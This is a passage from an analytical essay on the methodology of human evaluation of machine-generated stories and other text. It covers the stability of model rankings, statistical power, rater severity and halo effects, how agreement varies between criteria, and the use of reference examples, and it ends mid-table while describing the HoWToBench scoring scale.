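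SRP requires every significant difference in a study to recur. If a study finds 50 significant differences and each has an independent 99% chance of recurring, all 50 will recur only about 60% of the time. SRP values are therefore hard to compare between studies with different numbers of systems. A study that finds no significant differences always scores 1, because a repeated study has no differences to contradict. The three invented studies would have had a perfect SRP if they had all been too small to separate any of the models. For this reason, SRP needs to be reported with the number of significant differences.

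### Which rater should read what

Riley and colleagues couldn't afford to run hundreds of real studies, so they simulated them by drawing subsets of their ratings. They then changed one feature of the design at a time and compared the resulting stable ranking probabilities (SRP).

Stability improved most when one rater judged all the systems' translations of the same document, because the rater's harshness and reaction to that document then affect all the systems alike. For English–German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations freely. Giving each rater equal numbers of translations from every system, but from different documents, also helped. It generally helped less because it balances out a rater's harshness but not the rater's reactions to particular documents.

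The evidence for dividing the work equally among raters is mixed. Equal shares gave more stable rankings for English–German, but very unequal shares did better for English–Chinese. Riley and colleagues attribute this to an unusual pattern among the English–Chinese raters, who agreed about the systems overall but made noisier judgements of single documents. It therefore mattered little which person rated nearly all of a large batch. When several people shared the batch, each saw fewer documents, so the noise in their judgements had more effect. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, with clear guidelines and training to reduce that noise, but only one of their two datasets supports equal shares.

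They also tried adjusting each rater's scores by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. This helped most in poorly designed studies, where translations were assigned freely or work was shared very unequally. In well-designed studies the gain was usually modest, so they recommend the adjustment only weakly.

Finally, they compared two ways to spend a fixed budget. One rating each for $n$ documents consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings each for half as many. The variance model explains why. With $N$ texts and $K$ ratings per text, the noise in a model's average that depends on the number of texts is

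$$\frac{si}{N} + \frac{e}{NK}$$

where $si$ is how much a model's quality varies from prompt to prompt and $e$ is the leftover variance. If the budget $NK$ is fixed, the second term can't change, and halving the number of texts doubles the first. With the earlier invented variances of 0.20 and 0.345, a budget of 120 ratings per model gives 0.0045 for 120 texts rated once and 0.0062 for 60 texts rated twice.

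These simulations are a weaker test than real repeated studies. Each translation had only three ratings, so two simulated studies of the same documents, with one rating per translation, would share about a third of their ratings. Riley and colleagues also compared only studies that used the same documents, except when comparing single and double ratings. The results are good evidence about which designs are better, but they probably overstate how often a ranking would survive entirely new raters and texts.

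Steen and Markert (2021) came closer to a full repeat in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*. They recruited 60 online workers to judge four systems' summaries of 100 news articles, along with a set of human-written references. Three workers judged each summary for coherence, and three judged each for repetition in a separate study. They then split each study at random into halves that shared neither workers nor articles, and correlated the systems' average scores. Over 1,000 splits, the mean correlation was between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the criterion and on whether workers scored or ranked the summaries. Krippendorff's alpha, which measured the workers' agreement on single summaries, was only 0.18 to 0.43.

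With five sets of summaries, those correlations can be high even if neighbouring sets swap ranks. But Steen and Markert's comparison of designs supports the advice on budgets. For the same number of judgements, giving each worker a separate set of articles reproduced the full study's scores at least as well as having several workers judge the same articles, and usually better.

### When second ratings are worth the cost

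If each story has only one reader, researchers cannot measure how much readers agree about single stories. The advice to rate more texts therefore does not suit studies of text-level agreement. It also does not suit studies that need reliable scores for single texts, for example to select stories above a cut-off or to train an evaluator. To rank models and measure agreement in the same study, researchers can have every reader rate a shared subset of stories and divide the rest among them.

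Second ratings also matter when the aim is to predict the range of people's reactions. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between a model that reproduced human labels perfectly and a slightly worse one, using data such as social media comments labelled for toxicity. They looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell the two models apart reliably. For the toxicity data, they needed 2,500 ratings, one per comment, when they scored models against each comment's majority label. When they compared the full spread of labels, 1,000 ratings were enough, but with 120 per comment.

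Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, similarly found that for numerical ratings, even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare the choice between more items and more ratings per item to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand people who each try one meal can judge its overall quality, while 20 people who all try the same 50 meals reveal more about particular dishes.

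These results don't contradict Riley and colleagues. In the toxicity data, people's labels are the answer key for the models' predictions, whereas in a story study, people rate what the models wrote. Researchers should collect many ratings per story when testing how well an evaluator predicts differences among readers, but usually not when ranking the models that wrote the stories.

### Missed differences and false ones

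Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 0.8. Studies of generated text often have much lower power, and the rankings they produce may change if the study is repeated, even if every rater was careful.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined human evaluations from 41 papers at a 2019 language-processing conference. Most used 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three raters per item. In simulations based on several large sets of ratings, that design was underpowered unless the models differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even when the ratings were less noisy, detecting a difference of 0.05, or 0.2 points on the five-point scale, with 100 items required at least ten ratings per item.

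The top three EvolvR models score within 0.13 points of each other. The comparison is rough because their averages combine six criteria, which removes some noise. Still, a panel of four people reading about 20 stories per model would have little chance of telling them apart.

Summarization research has the same problem. According to *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), when two systems differed by one or two points on ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap, a human evaluation had a statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of about 0.20 with 100 texts and 0.50 with 500. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a finding that only 23% of papers on text generation report tests of statistical significance.

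Low power also distorts the differences that a study does find. When a small real difference has to look large to reach statistical significance, the studies that reach it are mostly those that overestimated the difference by chance. A repeated study will tend to find a smaller difference, and sometimes a reversed one.

Standard significance tests can also find differences that don't exist. Steen and Markert simulated systems of equal quality, with 100 documents and three judgements per summary. When the same three people judged everything, the tests found a significant difference in about 40% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. The tests treated the 300 judgements as independent, although they came from only three people, each of whom consistently preferred some systems to others. With 60 raters, the error rate fell to about 8%.

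Having few raters also reduces statistical power when the analysis does account for them. In another simulation, Steen and Markert kept the number of documents and judgements the same but used fewer raters, and power fell sharply. A fixed budget is therefore best spent on one rating for each of many texts, from as many different raters as the researchers can recruit and train. The shuffling test in SRP doesn't account for raters, so some of the significant differences it finds may also reflect the preferences of a few people.

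### Changing the raters

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 test what happens to a ranking when the raters change. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) describes a real repeat study, in which new assessors judged search results that others had judged for a 2019 evaluation. Agreement on single results was low, but the new ranking of the search systems correlated highly with the original. Both groups judged the same texts, so the study doesn't test whether the ranking would hold with new ones.

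*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) compared computer-generated speech in Indian languages and measured how many listeners a ranking needs. Smaller studies needed about 200 listeners with five systems, and about 100 with seven, for their rankings to reach an average rank correlation of 0.95 with the full study's ranking. This target is less strict than it sounds, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five systems lowers the correlation only from 1 to 0.9, so the average would be 0.95 if half of the smaller studies made one such swap. The listeners in each smaller study were also part of the full one, which raises the correlation.

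Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) define stability similarly in *STABLEVAL*. They rank the systems using all the raters, rank them again using a random subset, and take the average Kendall's tau between the two rankings. They also propose a scoring method meant to make rankings more stable. It estimates how often each rater gives each label to answers of each true quality level, then uses these rates to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, partly correct or incorrect. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the answer gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75 of a point, whereas a majority vote for "correct" would give it the full point.

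Bonagiri and colleagues tried this on MT-Bench, using 65 people's judgements of six models' answers. When they changed the subset of raters, the standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.26 under majority voting and 0.20 under STABLEVAL. Both methods gave the same order when all the raters were included. On two other datasets, each with only two systems, the rankings were perfectly stable under every method. On 39 medical summaries with two raters, STABLEVAL was less stable than majority voting (0.59 against 0.50).

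The gains are therefore small and depend on having many raters who disagree. The comparison also leaves out the plain average score, which most story studies use. Bonagiri and colleagues prove that STABLEVAL's rankings become fully stable as the number of texts grows, but the proof assumes that a rater's errors depend only on how good a text is, not on which model wrote it. A rater who consistently prefers one model's style breaks that assumption, and adding more texts can't average out the resulting disagreement.

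A ranking can also be stable and wrong. A method that ignored the ratings and listed the models alphabetically would produce the same ranking every time. Riley and colleagues make a similar point about their own measure, noting that a design that makes rankings more repeatable could also move them further from the true order.

### Reporting ties and intervals

Steen and Markert give each system the range of ranks that their tests could not rule out, whereas a numbered list from first to last would imply that the study distinguished every system from the next. Their coherence results, on a seven-point scale, were as follows.

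| Source of summaries | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 5.25 | 1 |
| Pointer generator | 4.81 | 2 |
| Human-written references | 4.33 | 3–4 |
| Abstractive sentence rewriter | 4.17 | 3–4 |
| Seneca | 3.52 | 5 |

The tie proved sensible. When other workers ranked the same summaries instead of scoring them, they placed the sentence rewriter slightly ahead of the references.

Giving each model a range of possible ranks is safer than sorting models into separate tied groups, because ties can overlap. A study may be unable to separate A from B, or B from C, and still show that A is better than C. B's range then overlaps with both of the others. Tests should also allow for the number of comparisons. Fifteen equally good models form 105 pairs, and uncorrected tests at the 5% level would produce about five false differences on average.

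Confidence intervals show how large the difference between two models might be, as well as whether it exists. Researchers often calculate them with the bootstrap. A program randomly draws as many prompts as the study used, allowing repeats, and draws raters in the same way. It then recalculates the difference between the two models' averages and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval should be for the difference, not for each model's average, because models that answered the same prompts share much of the noise.

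The program has to keep each rater's ratings together across texts. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested this on conversations that the same 123 people all labelled for safety. For one comparison with 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when the program drew new raters for each conversation and 0.045 when it kept the same raters throughout. In the toxicity data, a different group of people labelled each batch of comments. Keeping the batches intact raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to as many as 2,500. Repeating such a calculation requires knowing who gave each rating, but Steen and Markert found that only 26 of 95 summarization studies fully described how they divided the work among raters.

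Even a correct bootstrap is crude with very few raters. If we resampled the four EvolvR experts, on average one sample in 64 would contain the same expert four times. A mixed-effects model is an alternative that estimates the effects of raters and texts directly, but four people are still little evidence about readers in general. The published EvolvR averages would be consistent with a table that ranks the imitation model fourth and gives each of the other three models a rank range of 1–3.

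## Why agreement differs from one criterion to another

Researchers often expect raters to agree more on objective criteria, such as relevance and grammar, than on subjective ones, such as surprise and engagement. The reasoning is that two people can check a story against its prompt, or look for grammatical mistakes, without sharing a taste in stories, but how engaging a story is depends partly on the reader.

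The four EvolvR experts did agree most about relevance, but they agreed no more about coherence than about empathy. Other studies also give the claim mixed support. Raters usually agree closely about relevance, but they often agree less about coherence and grammar than about criteria that sound like matters of taste.

### Where coherence ranks

HANNA is a larger test of the same six criteria. Chhun and colleagues report an absolute-agreement ICC for the average of three crowd workers. The last column gives the equivalent ICC for a single worker, calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula.

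| Criterion | ICC, average of three | 95% interval | ICC, one worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.56 | 0.48–0.63 | 0.30 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.18–0.65 | 0.24 |
| Engagement | 0.46 | 0.34–0.55 | 0.22 |
| Empathy | 0.34 | 0.25–0.41 | 0.15 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.10–0.48 | 0.12 |
| Surprise | 0.28 | 0.16–0.37 | 0.11 |

Agreement is lowest for surprise, as expected, but it is only 0.01 higher for coherence. Chhun and colleagues describe engagement as "a more subjective criterion", yet the workers agreed more about engagement than about coherence. Coherence has a single-worker ICC of 0.12, which means that only about an eighth of the variance in its scores reflects differences between stories that other workers would also see.

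This order is uncertain because the intervals for relevance and coherence are so wide that either criterion could belong almost anywhere in the list. The only clear differences are between complexity and empathy and between complexity and surprise.

HANNA's stories came from GPT-2 and other models of its time. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) had experts judge stronger writing. The researchers took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and gave a one-sentence summary of each plot to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, which each wrote a story of similar length. The ten experts were creative-writing teachers, literary agents and trained writers. Three of them judged each story by answering 14 yes-or-no questions adapted from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a standard measure of creativity in people.

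Fleiss's kappa averaged 0.41 over the 14 tests. The experts agreed most, at 0.66, on whether an average reader would get an original idea from the story and on whether it had more than one level of meaning. They agreed least, at 0.27, on coherence and on the balance between dramatized scenes and summary. The common claim predicts higher agreement on fluency than on originality, but the three originality tests averaged 0.49 and the five fluency tests, which include coherence and pacing, averaged 0.36.

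A newer study with professional raters found a similar order. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained small Qwen 2.5 models to plan a novel's next chapter before writing it. To check agreement, they collected three judgements on each of 20 pairs of chapters from people who work in creative writing. Fleiss's kappa was lowest for language use (0.06), followed by characters (0.10), plot (0.18), development (0.19), overall quality (0.21) and creativity (0.22). With only 20 pairs, each value has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the order could easily be due to chance.

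Raters can also agree well about their reactions to a story. The Psychological Depth Scale, published in 2024, covers authenticity, empathy, engagement, the emotion a story provokes and narrative complexity. Most of the scale concerns the reader's response, yet its reported Krippendorff's alpha is 0.72, above Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67.

Some studies report a single agreement figure for all their criteria combined, which can't show whether agreement differs between criteria. In *A Confederacy of Models*, Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023) asked 12 language models and five creative-writing students to narrate a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of a comic novel. Ten other students scored the 65 stories on ten criteria, with two raters per story. Linearly weighted kappa across all criteria was 0.48, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.54.

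This pooled kappa may also overstate how well the raters agreed. The average score was 7.3 out of 10 for spelling, grammar and layout but 3.4 for dark humour. Two raters who both gave low marks for humour would count as agreeing even if they disagreed about which stories were funny. The ratings are public, so other researchers could calculate agreement on each criterion separately.

### Relevance and grammar

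Grammar should easily support the claim. *The Next Chapter* (Xie, Cohn and Lau, 2023) compared GPT-3 with earlier story generators and human writers on three collections: five-sentence stories, ten-sentence fiction and news stories of about 20 sentences. Three crowd workers scored each of 320 stories from 1 to 5. Fifteen university volunteers then scored a new set written from different prompts, again with three people per story.

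The researchers defined fluency as grammatical correctness and described what each score meant. They correlated each person's scores with the average of the other two people's scores. The table averages these correlations over the three collections.

| Criterion | Crowd workers | University volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness to the prompt | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Logicality | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Coherence | 0.68 | 0.51 |
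| Interestingness | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Fluency | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Agreement was highest on relatedness and relatively low on interestingness, as the claim predicts. But both groups agreed least about grammar. Xie and colleagues looked through the crowd workers' ratings and found that some workers were much stricter about grammar than others.

On the five-sentence stories, fluency had the most agreement of any criterion when measured by exact matches, with all three volunteers giving the same score 39% of the time. The correlation was still only 0.42, because nearly all the fluency scores were 4 or 5.

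Story length may affect agreement as much as the criterion does. Among crowd workers, the average correlation over all five criteria was 0.74 for five-sentence stories and 0.54 for news stories, a slightly larger gap than the one between relatedness and fluency. Raters have more to consider in a long text, though the collections also differ in genre and in the models compared. The volunteers also agreed least on news stories, but they agreed slightly more on the ten-sentence fiction than on the five-sentence stories.

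### Texts that hardly differ

When texts are nearly equal on a criterion, even careful raters will have a low correlation or kappa. Gurung and Lapata's result for language is probably an example. They checked agreement on the two versions of the model that they expected to differ least, one that wrote the chapter directly and one that planned it first. The chapters were of similar length, and unique words made up 32.7% of the chapters from one version and 31.8% from the other, so there was little difference in language for the raters to agree about.

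The opposite happens when a study mixes very good texts with weak ones. In *Art or Artifice?*, the *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the tests, while the three models' stories passed between 9% and 30%. Suppose the experts could tell the four sources apart, but agreed about nothing else. They would still have a fairly high kappa, which follows from the published pass rates. If $p_w$ is the share of yes answers for source $w$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over the four sources, then

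$$\kappa_{\text{source}} = \frac{\frac{1}{4}\sum_w (p_w - \bar{p})^2}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}$$

For the test of an original theme, the pass rates were 0% for GPT-3.5, 19% for GPT-4, 11% for Claude and 75% for *The New Yorker*. The formula gives 0.43. The table shows the same calculation for every test.

| Test | Reported kappa | Kappa from the sources alone |
|---|---|---|
| Originality in theme | 0.66 | 0.43 |
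| Rhetorical complexity (levels of meaning) | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Ending | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Perspective and voice | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Originality in form | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Originality in thought (no clichés) | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Pacing | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Surprising but fitting turns | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Language and literary devices | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| World-building | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Emotional flexibility | 0.32 | 0.38 |
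| Character development | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Scene and summary | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| **Average** | **0.41** | **0.40** |

On average, the experts agreed no more than they would have if they could only tell the sources apart. Chance variation in the pass rates makes the last column slightly too high, but not enough to change this conclusion. The two columns correlate at 0.70 across the tests, so a large part of the difference in agreement between criteria comes from how far apart the sources were.

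Agreement on coherence is low in this table partly because the models wrote relatively coherent stories. Claude's stories passed the coherence test 56% of the time, but passed the rhetorical complexity test only 6% of the time. Nearly all of the 0.66 agreement on rhetorical complexity comes from the gap between stories from *The New Yorker* and stories by the models, so the test would be of little use for choosing between two stories by GPT-4.

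For originality in theme, by contrast, kappa is about 0.40 after removing the differences between sources in the same way as for the EvolvR correlations. The experts therefore agreed to some extent about which stories by the same source had original ideas. This is good evidence that raters can agree about a quality that sounds subjective.

Differences between systems may also partly explain why agreement in HANNA varied by criterion. The ten systems' average scores ranged from 1.45 to 2.80 for complexity, the criterion with the most agreement, but only from 1.56 to 2.22 for surprise, the one with the least. However, relevance had the second-highest agreement even though its range was almost as narrow as that of surprise.

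Researchers can test whether low agreement comes from a lack of spread by having the same raters score texts that vary more on the criterion. For grammar, they could add different numbers of mistakes to copies of the same story. If agreement rises sharply, the raters were already able to judge grammar. Reporting agreement within each model's stories would also help show whether spread is the cause.

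### Questions that contain several questions

The coherence test in *Art or Artifice?* asks whether the elements of the story form a "unified, engaging, and satisfying whole", so it is partly about the reader's enjoyment. One expert might pass a dull but unified story for its unity, and another might fail it for being unsatisfying, even though they agree completely about what is on the page.

The test for originality in theme has experts judge what an "average reader" would get from the story. This may encourage them to set aside their own tastes, which would help explain why they agreed more on this test, but nobody has checked by asking the same question with and without the reference to an average reader.

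Xie and colleagues took more care to separate coherence from related qualities. They asked raters how well the sentences fitted together, and had them score common sense separately as "logicality". In the examples they gave raters, a text about a boy who loves reading is incoherent but logical if he hates the book his parent bought him, and coherent but illogical if he loves writing with an apple. Raters agreed more on coherence in this study than in HANNA or *Art or Artifice?*, though the coefficients and stories are too different for a direct comparison.

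Other criteria leave raters even more to decide for themselves. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams used ten criteria, one of which covers vocabulary, imagery, setting, themes, dialogue, characterization and point of view in a single score. A rater must decide how much a vivid setting makes up for wooden dialogue. HANNA's surprise score is for the ending. If a story breaks off, one rater might give it a low score for having no proper ending, while another might find the break surprising.

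A longer definition doesn't necessarily improve agreement. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* read an expanded explanation of each test, which GPT-4 had drafted and three experts had corrected, but their kappa for coherence was only 0.27.

Raters' written reasons can show whether the definition of a criterion caused a disagreement. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected and published a justification for each of the 2,016 answers. If two experts disagree about coherence because one writes about the plot and the other about whether the story held their attention, they interpreted the criterion differently. But if they cite the same passage and draw opposite conclusions, a better definition is unlikely to make them agree. For stronger evidence, researchers could randomly assign raters to a broad or a narrow definition and compare how well each group agrees about the same stories.

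### On the page or in the reader

Raters are likely to agree more about spelling than about empathy, because any reader can point to a spelling mistake in the text, while empathy also depends on the reader. Readers can agree about what a character does but differ in how well they understand what that character feels.

Automatic metrics offer a rough way to tell these cases apart. Word counts depend only on the text, not on a reader's reaction to it, so if they predict human scores, something visible in the text must correlate with those scores. Chhun and colleagues tested 72 automatic metrics on HANNA. For each criterion, the table shows the best correlation between a metric and human scores among stories from the same prompt. The last column divides this correlation by the square root of the criterion's ICC to correct for noise in the human scores.

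| Criterion | Best metric's correlation | Adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Engagement | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Surprise | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Empathy | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The adjustment is approximate, because the ICCs cover all the stories and the correlations compare only stories that share a prompt. Still, complexity ranks first and empathy last, which fits the idea that raters agree more when the evidence is visible in the text. Coherence doesn't fit, because the crowd workers agreed poorly about it even though its best predictor, how often a story repeated the same three-word phrases, is easy to see. Their poor agreement is therefore unlikely to come from a lack of visible evidence.

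The best way to identify a personal reaction is to ask the same people to score the same stories again some weeks later. If one reader gives a story 5 for empathy both times and another gives it 2 both times, their reactions are stable and different. If each reader's scores change between rounds, the disagreement is mostly noise. HANNA can't distinguish the two because no worker scored a story twice. Raters could also underline the passages behind each score, as translators do when they mark errors.

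Besides measuring average disagreement, researchers can study which texts cause it. Dumas, Acar and colleagues (2023) did this for children's answers on creativity tests in *What Makes Children's Responses to Creativity Assessments Difficult to Judge Reliably?* They point out that even reliable, trained judges will always disagree somewhat about originality. A similar study of stories could test whether readers disagree most about ambiguous endings, unusual styles or something else.

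### Different standards for the same evidence

Raters can see the same thing, understand the question in the same way and still give different scores. For example, two raters might both find the same three small grammatical mistakes in a story. On Xie and colleagues' scale, a 4 is for slight errors that don't affect understanding, and a 3 is for a few errors that don't affect it too much. One rater might give the story a 4 and the other a 3 because they disagree about how much three mistakes should lower the score.

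Raters can count the same mistakes and still turn that count into different scores, so agreement can be low even on the most objective criterion in a study. Different people read each story in Xie and colleagues' study, as in HANNA, so these differences in scoring also lowered the correlation.

HANNA's wide intervals for relevance and coherence are probably another sign that workers applied different standards. With about 1,000 stories, random variation in which stories were chosen can't make the intervals that wide. But the ICC that Chhun and colleagues used counts differences in severity as error and estimates them from only three columns of scores, and this estimate becomes very uncertain when the columns have clearly different averages. So the workers may have ordered the stories by relevance and coherence more consistently than their ICCs suggest.

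A consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC would confirm that some raters are stricter than others. Researchers need to compare the two for each criterion, because someone who is strict about grammar may be generous about plot. They also need scores from several people for the same stories, and a record of who gave each score.

### When overall liking affects every score

A rater who loves a story may give it high marks for everything, including qualities they would otherwise have found ordinary. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It raises agreement on every criterion when raters all like the same stories and lowers it when they like different ones, even on a criterion as factual as grammar.

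In HANNA, the rank correlations between criteria average 0.41. Chhun and colleagues conclude from this that the six criteria measure distinct qualities. But the highest of these correlations, 0.62 between coherence and engagement, is hard to explain without some kind of spillover. Suppose a worker's errors on one criterion had nothing to do with their errors on the other. Noise in both sets of scores would then limit how closely the average scores could correlate. With $R_c$ and $R_e$ for the two ICCs, the limit is

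$$r_{ce} \leq \sqrt{R_c R_e} = \sqrt{0.29 \times 0.46} = 0.37$$

Even using the upper ends of both 95% intervals, the limit is only 0.51. The reported figure is Kendall's tau, which is usually lower than Pearson's $r$ on the same data, so the true gap is probably larger. The ICCs and the correlation come from slightly different calculations, so this is strong evidence but not proof. It suggests that workers who rated a story's coherence higher than others did also tended to rate its engagement higher. They may have liked the story more or been more generous on both criteria.

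The experts in *Art or Artifice?* show signs of the same thing. Their counts of how many of the 14 tests a story passed correlate at 0.69, compared with an average kappa of 0.41 for single tests. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe this as strong agreement on the totals. But adding up 14 answers should have helped more than that. The variance between the four sources' overall pass rates is 0.080, and the variance left over on a single test averages 0.135. If an expert's errors on different tests were unrelated, the totals would correlate at about

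$$\frac{0.080}{0.080 + 0.135/14} = 0.89$$

A correlation as low as 0.69 means that the leftover variance in the totals is nearly four times what unrelated errors would produce. An expert who was unusually generous to a story on one test was therefore probably generous to it on others. This could again be a halo effect, or some experts may say yes more often than others. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams's totals correlate at only 0.58 although each adds up ten scores, which suggests that their raters' judgements on one criterion also influenced their judgements on others.

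Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend that one expert answer all 14 questions about a story, because the totals are more reproducible than single answers. That is a good reason to use all the questions, but not to give them all to one person. If the experts' preferences or habits carry over from question to question, dividing the questions among several experts should make the totals even more reproducible, though each expert would have to read the whole story.

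Anyone with the individual scores can test for spillover by calculating two correlations between coherence and engagement. One uses both scores from the same person, and the other uses coherence scores from one person and engagement scores from another. If coherent stories are more engaging, both correlations will be high. If the same-person correlation is 0.6 and the two-person correlation is 0.2, most of the same-person correlation comes from the raters. The test doesn't detect a halo effect that all raters share, such as a fondness for happy endings.

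Having different people score each criterion keeps one person's score on one criterion from affecting their score on another. Steen and Markert did this by running separate studies of coherence and repetition. Someone who enjoyed a text may still score its coherence too high, but their enjoyment can't also affect its scores on other criteria.

### How much of the claim is true

Raters usually agree more about relevance than about other criteria. Relevance had the most agreement in the EvolvR study and among both of Xie and colleagues' groups, and the second most in HANNA. But this depends on the stories differing in relevance. Pham and colleagues' annotators found nearly all the Frankentexts relevant, and their kappa was lower for relevance than for coherence. As models get better at following prompts, fewer stories will be irrelevant, and relevance may stop being the criterion with the most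 agreement in other studies too.

Objective criteria don't consistently get more agreement than subjective ones. Grammar is one of the most objective criteria for stories, but it had the least agreement in Xie and colleagues' study. Experts agreed more about original themes than about coherence, even after differences between sources were removed. Interestingness and engagement had low agreement in some studies, but HANNA's workers agreed more about engagement than about coherence.

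Most of this evidence comes from models several generations old. EvolvR and the study by Gurung and Lapata are more recent, but both used small Qwen 2.5 models. Stronger models make fewer grammatical mistakes, so correlations for grammar are likely to fall further, even if raters give the same score more often. A researcher choosing criteria today would learn more from a pilot in which several people score the same stories by current models than from deciding in advance which criteria are objective.

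## Reference examples and anchoring

When raters apply different standards to the same evidence, one remedy is to show them all the same reference examples, or anchors, often with scores attached. If everyone has read one story that scores 2 for coherence and another that scores 4, they can judge new stories against those two.

Psychologists use "anchoring" to mean a bias in which a number or example that people see first pulls their later judgements towards it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65.

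A single reference example, such as a story with a score of 4, may both help raters understand what a 4 means and bias their scores towards 4. Either effect can increase agreement, so higher agreement doesn't show which one occurred.

### Sample scripts in essay marking

Essay examiners have long used examples to calibrate their marking. The details vary, but a typical procedure goes like this:

1. Senior examiners read a batch of real essays and choose several for each grade, including some close to the boundary between two grades.
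2. They agree on a mark for each essay and write down their reasons.
3. The other examiners study these sample scripts, then mark a practice set without seeing the agreed marks.
4. Examiners whose marks are too far off get more training, or don't take part.
5. During the real marking, supervisors slip in more essays with agreed marks, to catch anyone whose standards have drifted.

Several scripts per grade show examiners that there is more than one way to earn a 4. With only one, they might reward essays for resembling it. The practice set then tests whether they can apply the standard to essays they haven't studied, but it measures only their agreement with the senior examiners. If the senior examiners give long essays too much credit, a new examiner has to do the same to pass.

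Studies of generated text rarely go this far. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), which tested a method for choosing a language model's next word, did more than most by giving crowd workers a description of the kind of text that belongs at different levels of the scale and several example stories that met or failed each criterion. An attention check caught careless workers, but there was no practice set to test whether the others had learned the scale.

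A few examples may not be enough to improve evaluators' accuracy or agreement. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) tested three short forms of training for crowd workers who had to tell machine-written text from human writing. Synced (2021), a technology news site, reports that training with examples and training with side-by-side comparisons worked best. But none of the three significantly improved detection, and agreement stayed low for all three kinds of text tested.

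### A human story beside each machine story

HANNA's workers saw the human-written story for the same prompt beside each story they rated. Chhun and colleagues included the human-written story on the advice of Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*.

Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 papers on open-ended generation and found that most left out crucial details about their use of crowd workers. They also had crowd workers and English teachers rate stories written by people and by a language model. The teachers' ratings distinguished the human stories from the machine's, but the crowd workers' did not, even when the researchers hired only workers with strong qualifications. The crowd workers' ratings improved when the researchers showed them a machine story and a human one side by side.

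This is better evidence than a rise in agreement would be, because the researchers knew which stories people had written and could check the ratings against that. It still leaves some doubt about what the workers learned, because a worker who saw both stories might recognize the machine's and mark it down on every criterion. Telling human-written stories from machine-generated ones is also easier than ranking several models, which is what most studies need raters to do.

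HANNA's human reference stories had no scores attached, so workers couldn't learn from them what a 2 or a 4 meant. Workers also disagreed about how good these stories were. The one about the exterminator in the afterlife received complexity scores of 1, 3 and 4. Workers who disagree this much about a reference don't share a standard for scoring other stories.

The reference also changed with every prompt. If a very good human story made all ten machine stories for its prompt look worse, every worker would tend to score them lower, which would add to the prompt variance, $i$. The pooled correlation would rise, although the workers would agree no better about which machine story was best. Chhun and colleagues had no group that worked without the human stories, so we can't tell from their data what effect those stories had. Agreement between single workers was low even with the human stories.

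### Crowd ratings as a benchmark for experts

Wang and colleagues required their four experts to use HANNA's human ratings as a benchmark, to keep their standards consistent. This gave the experts a common starting point, but the benchmark was unreliable. The exterminator story's coherence scores, for example, ranged from 2 to 5 and averaged 3.67, and three other workers might well have produced a different average. A screenwriter who thinks the story is perfectly coherent would learn from that average to score less generously, and one who finds it confusing would learn to score more generously.

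Anchoring screenwriters to the crowd's ratings also weakens the reason for hiring them. They may notice things in a story that crowd workers miss, but the more closely they follow the crowd's ratings, the less this expertise can affect their scores.

The benchmark may also have favoured some of the models. The evaluators that guided the training of the pointwise and EvolvR models had learned from the same HANNA scores used to calibrate the experts. If HANNA's workers gave too much credit to dramatic endings, for example, the evaluators would have learned to reward such endings, the two models would have learned to write them, and the experts would have been more likely to reward them too. The base model, which had no such training, would have been at a disadvantage. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the base model trails the EvolvR model by only 0.13 points, so even a small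 bias could matter.

### A reference worth four points

*HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tied the scale to a reference more directly. It contains 1,302 writing tasks in Chinese, based on texts by professional writers. In one kind of task, a model fills in paragraphs that the researchers removed from a text. Raters then compared the model's paragraphs with a reference, usually the original passage, that counted as a 4.

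| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Better than the reference, with no basic errors |
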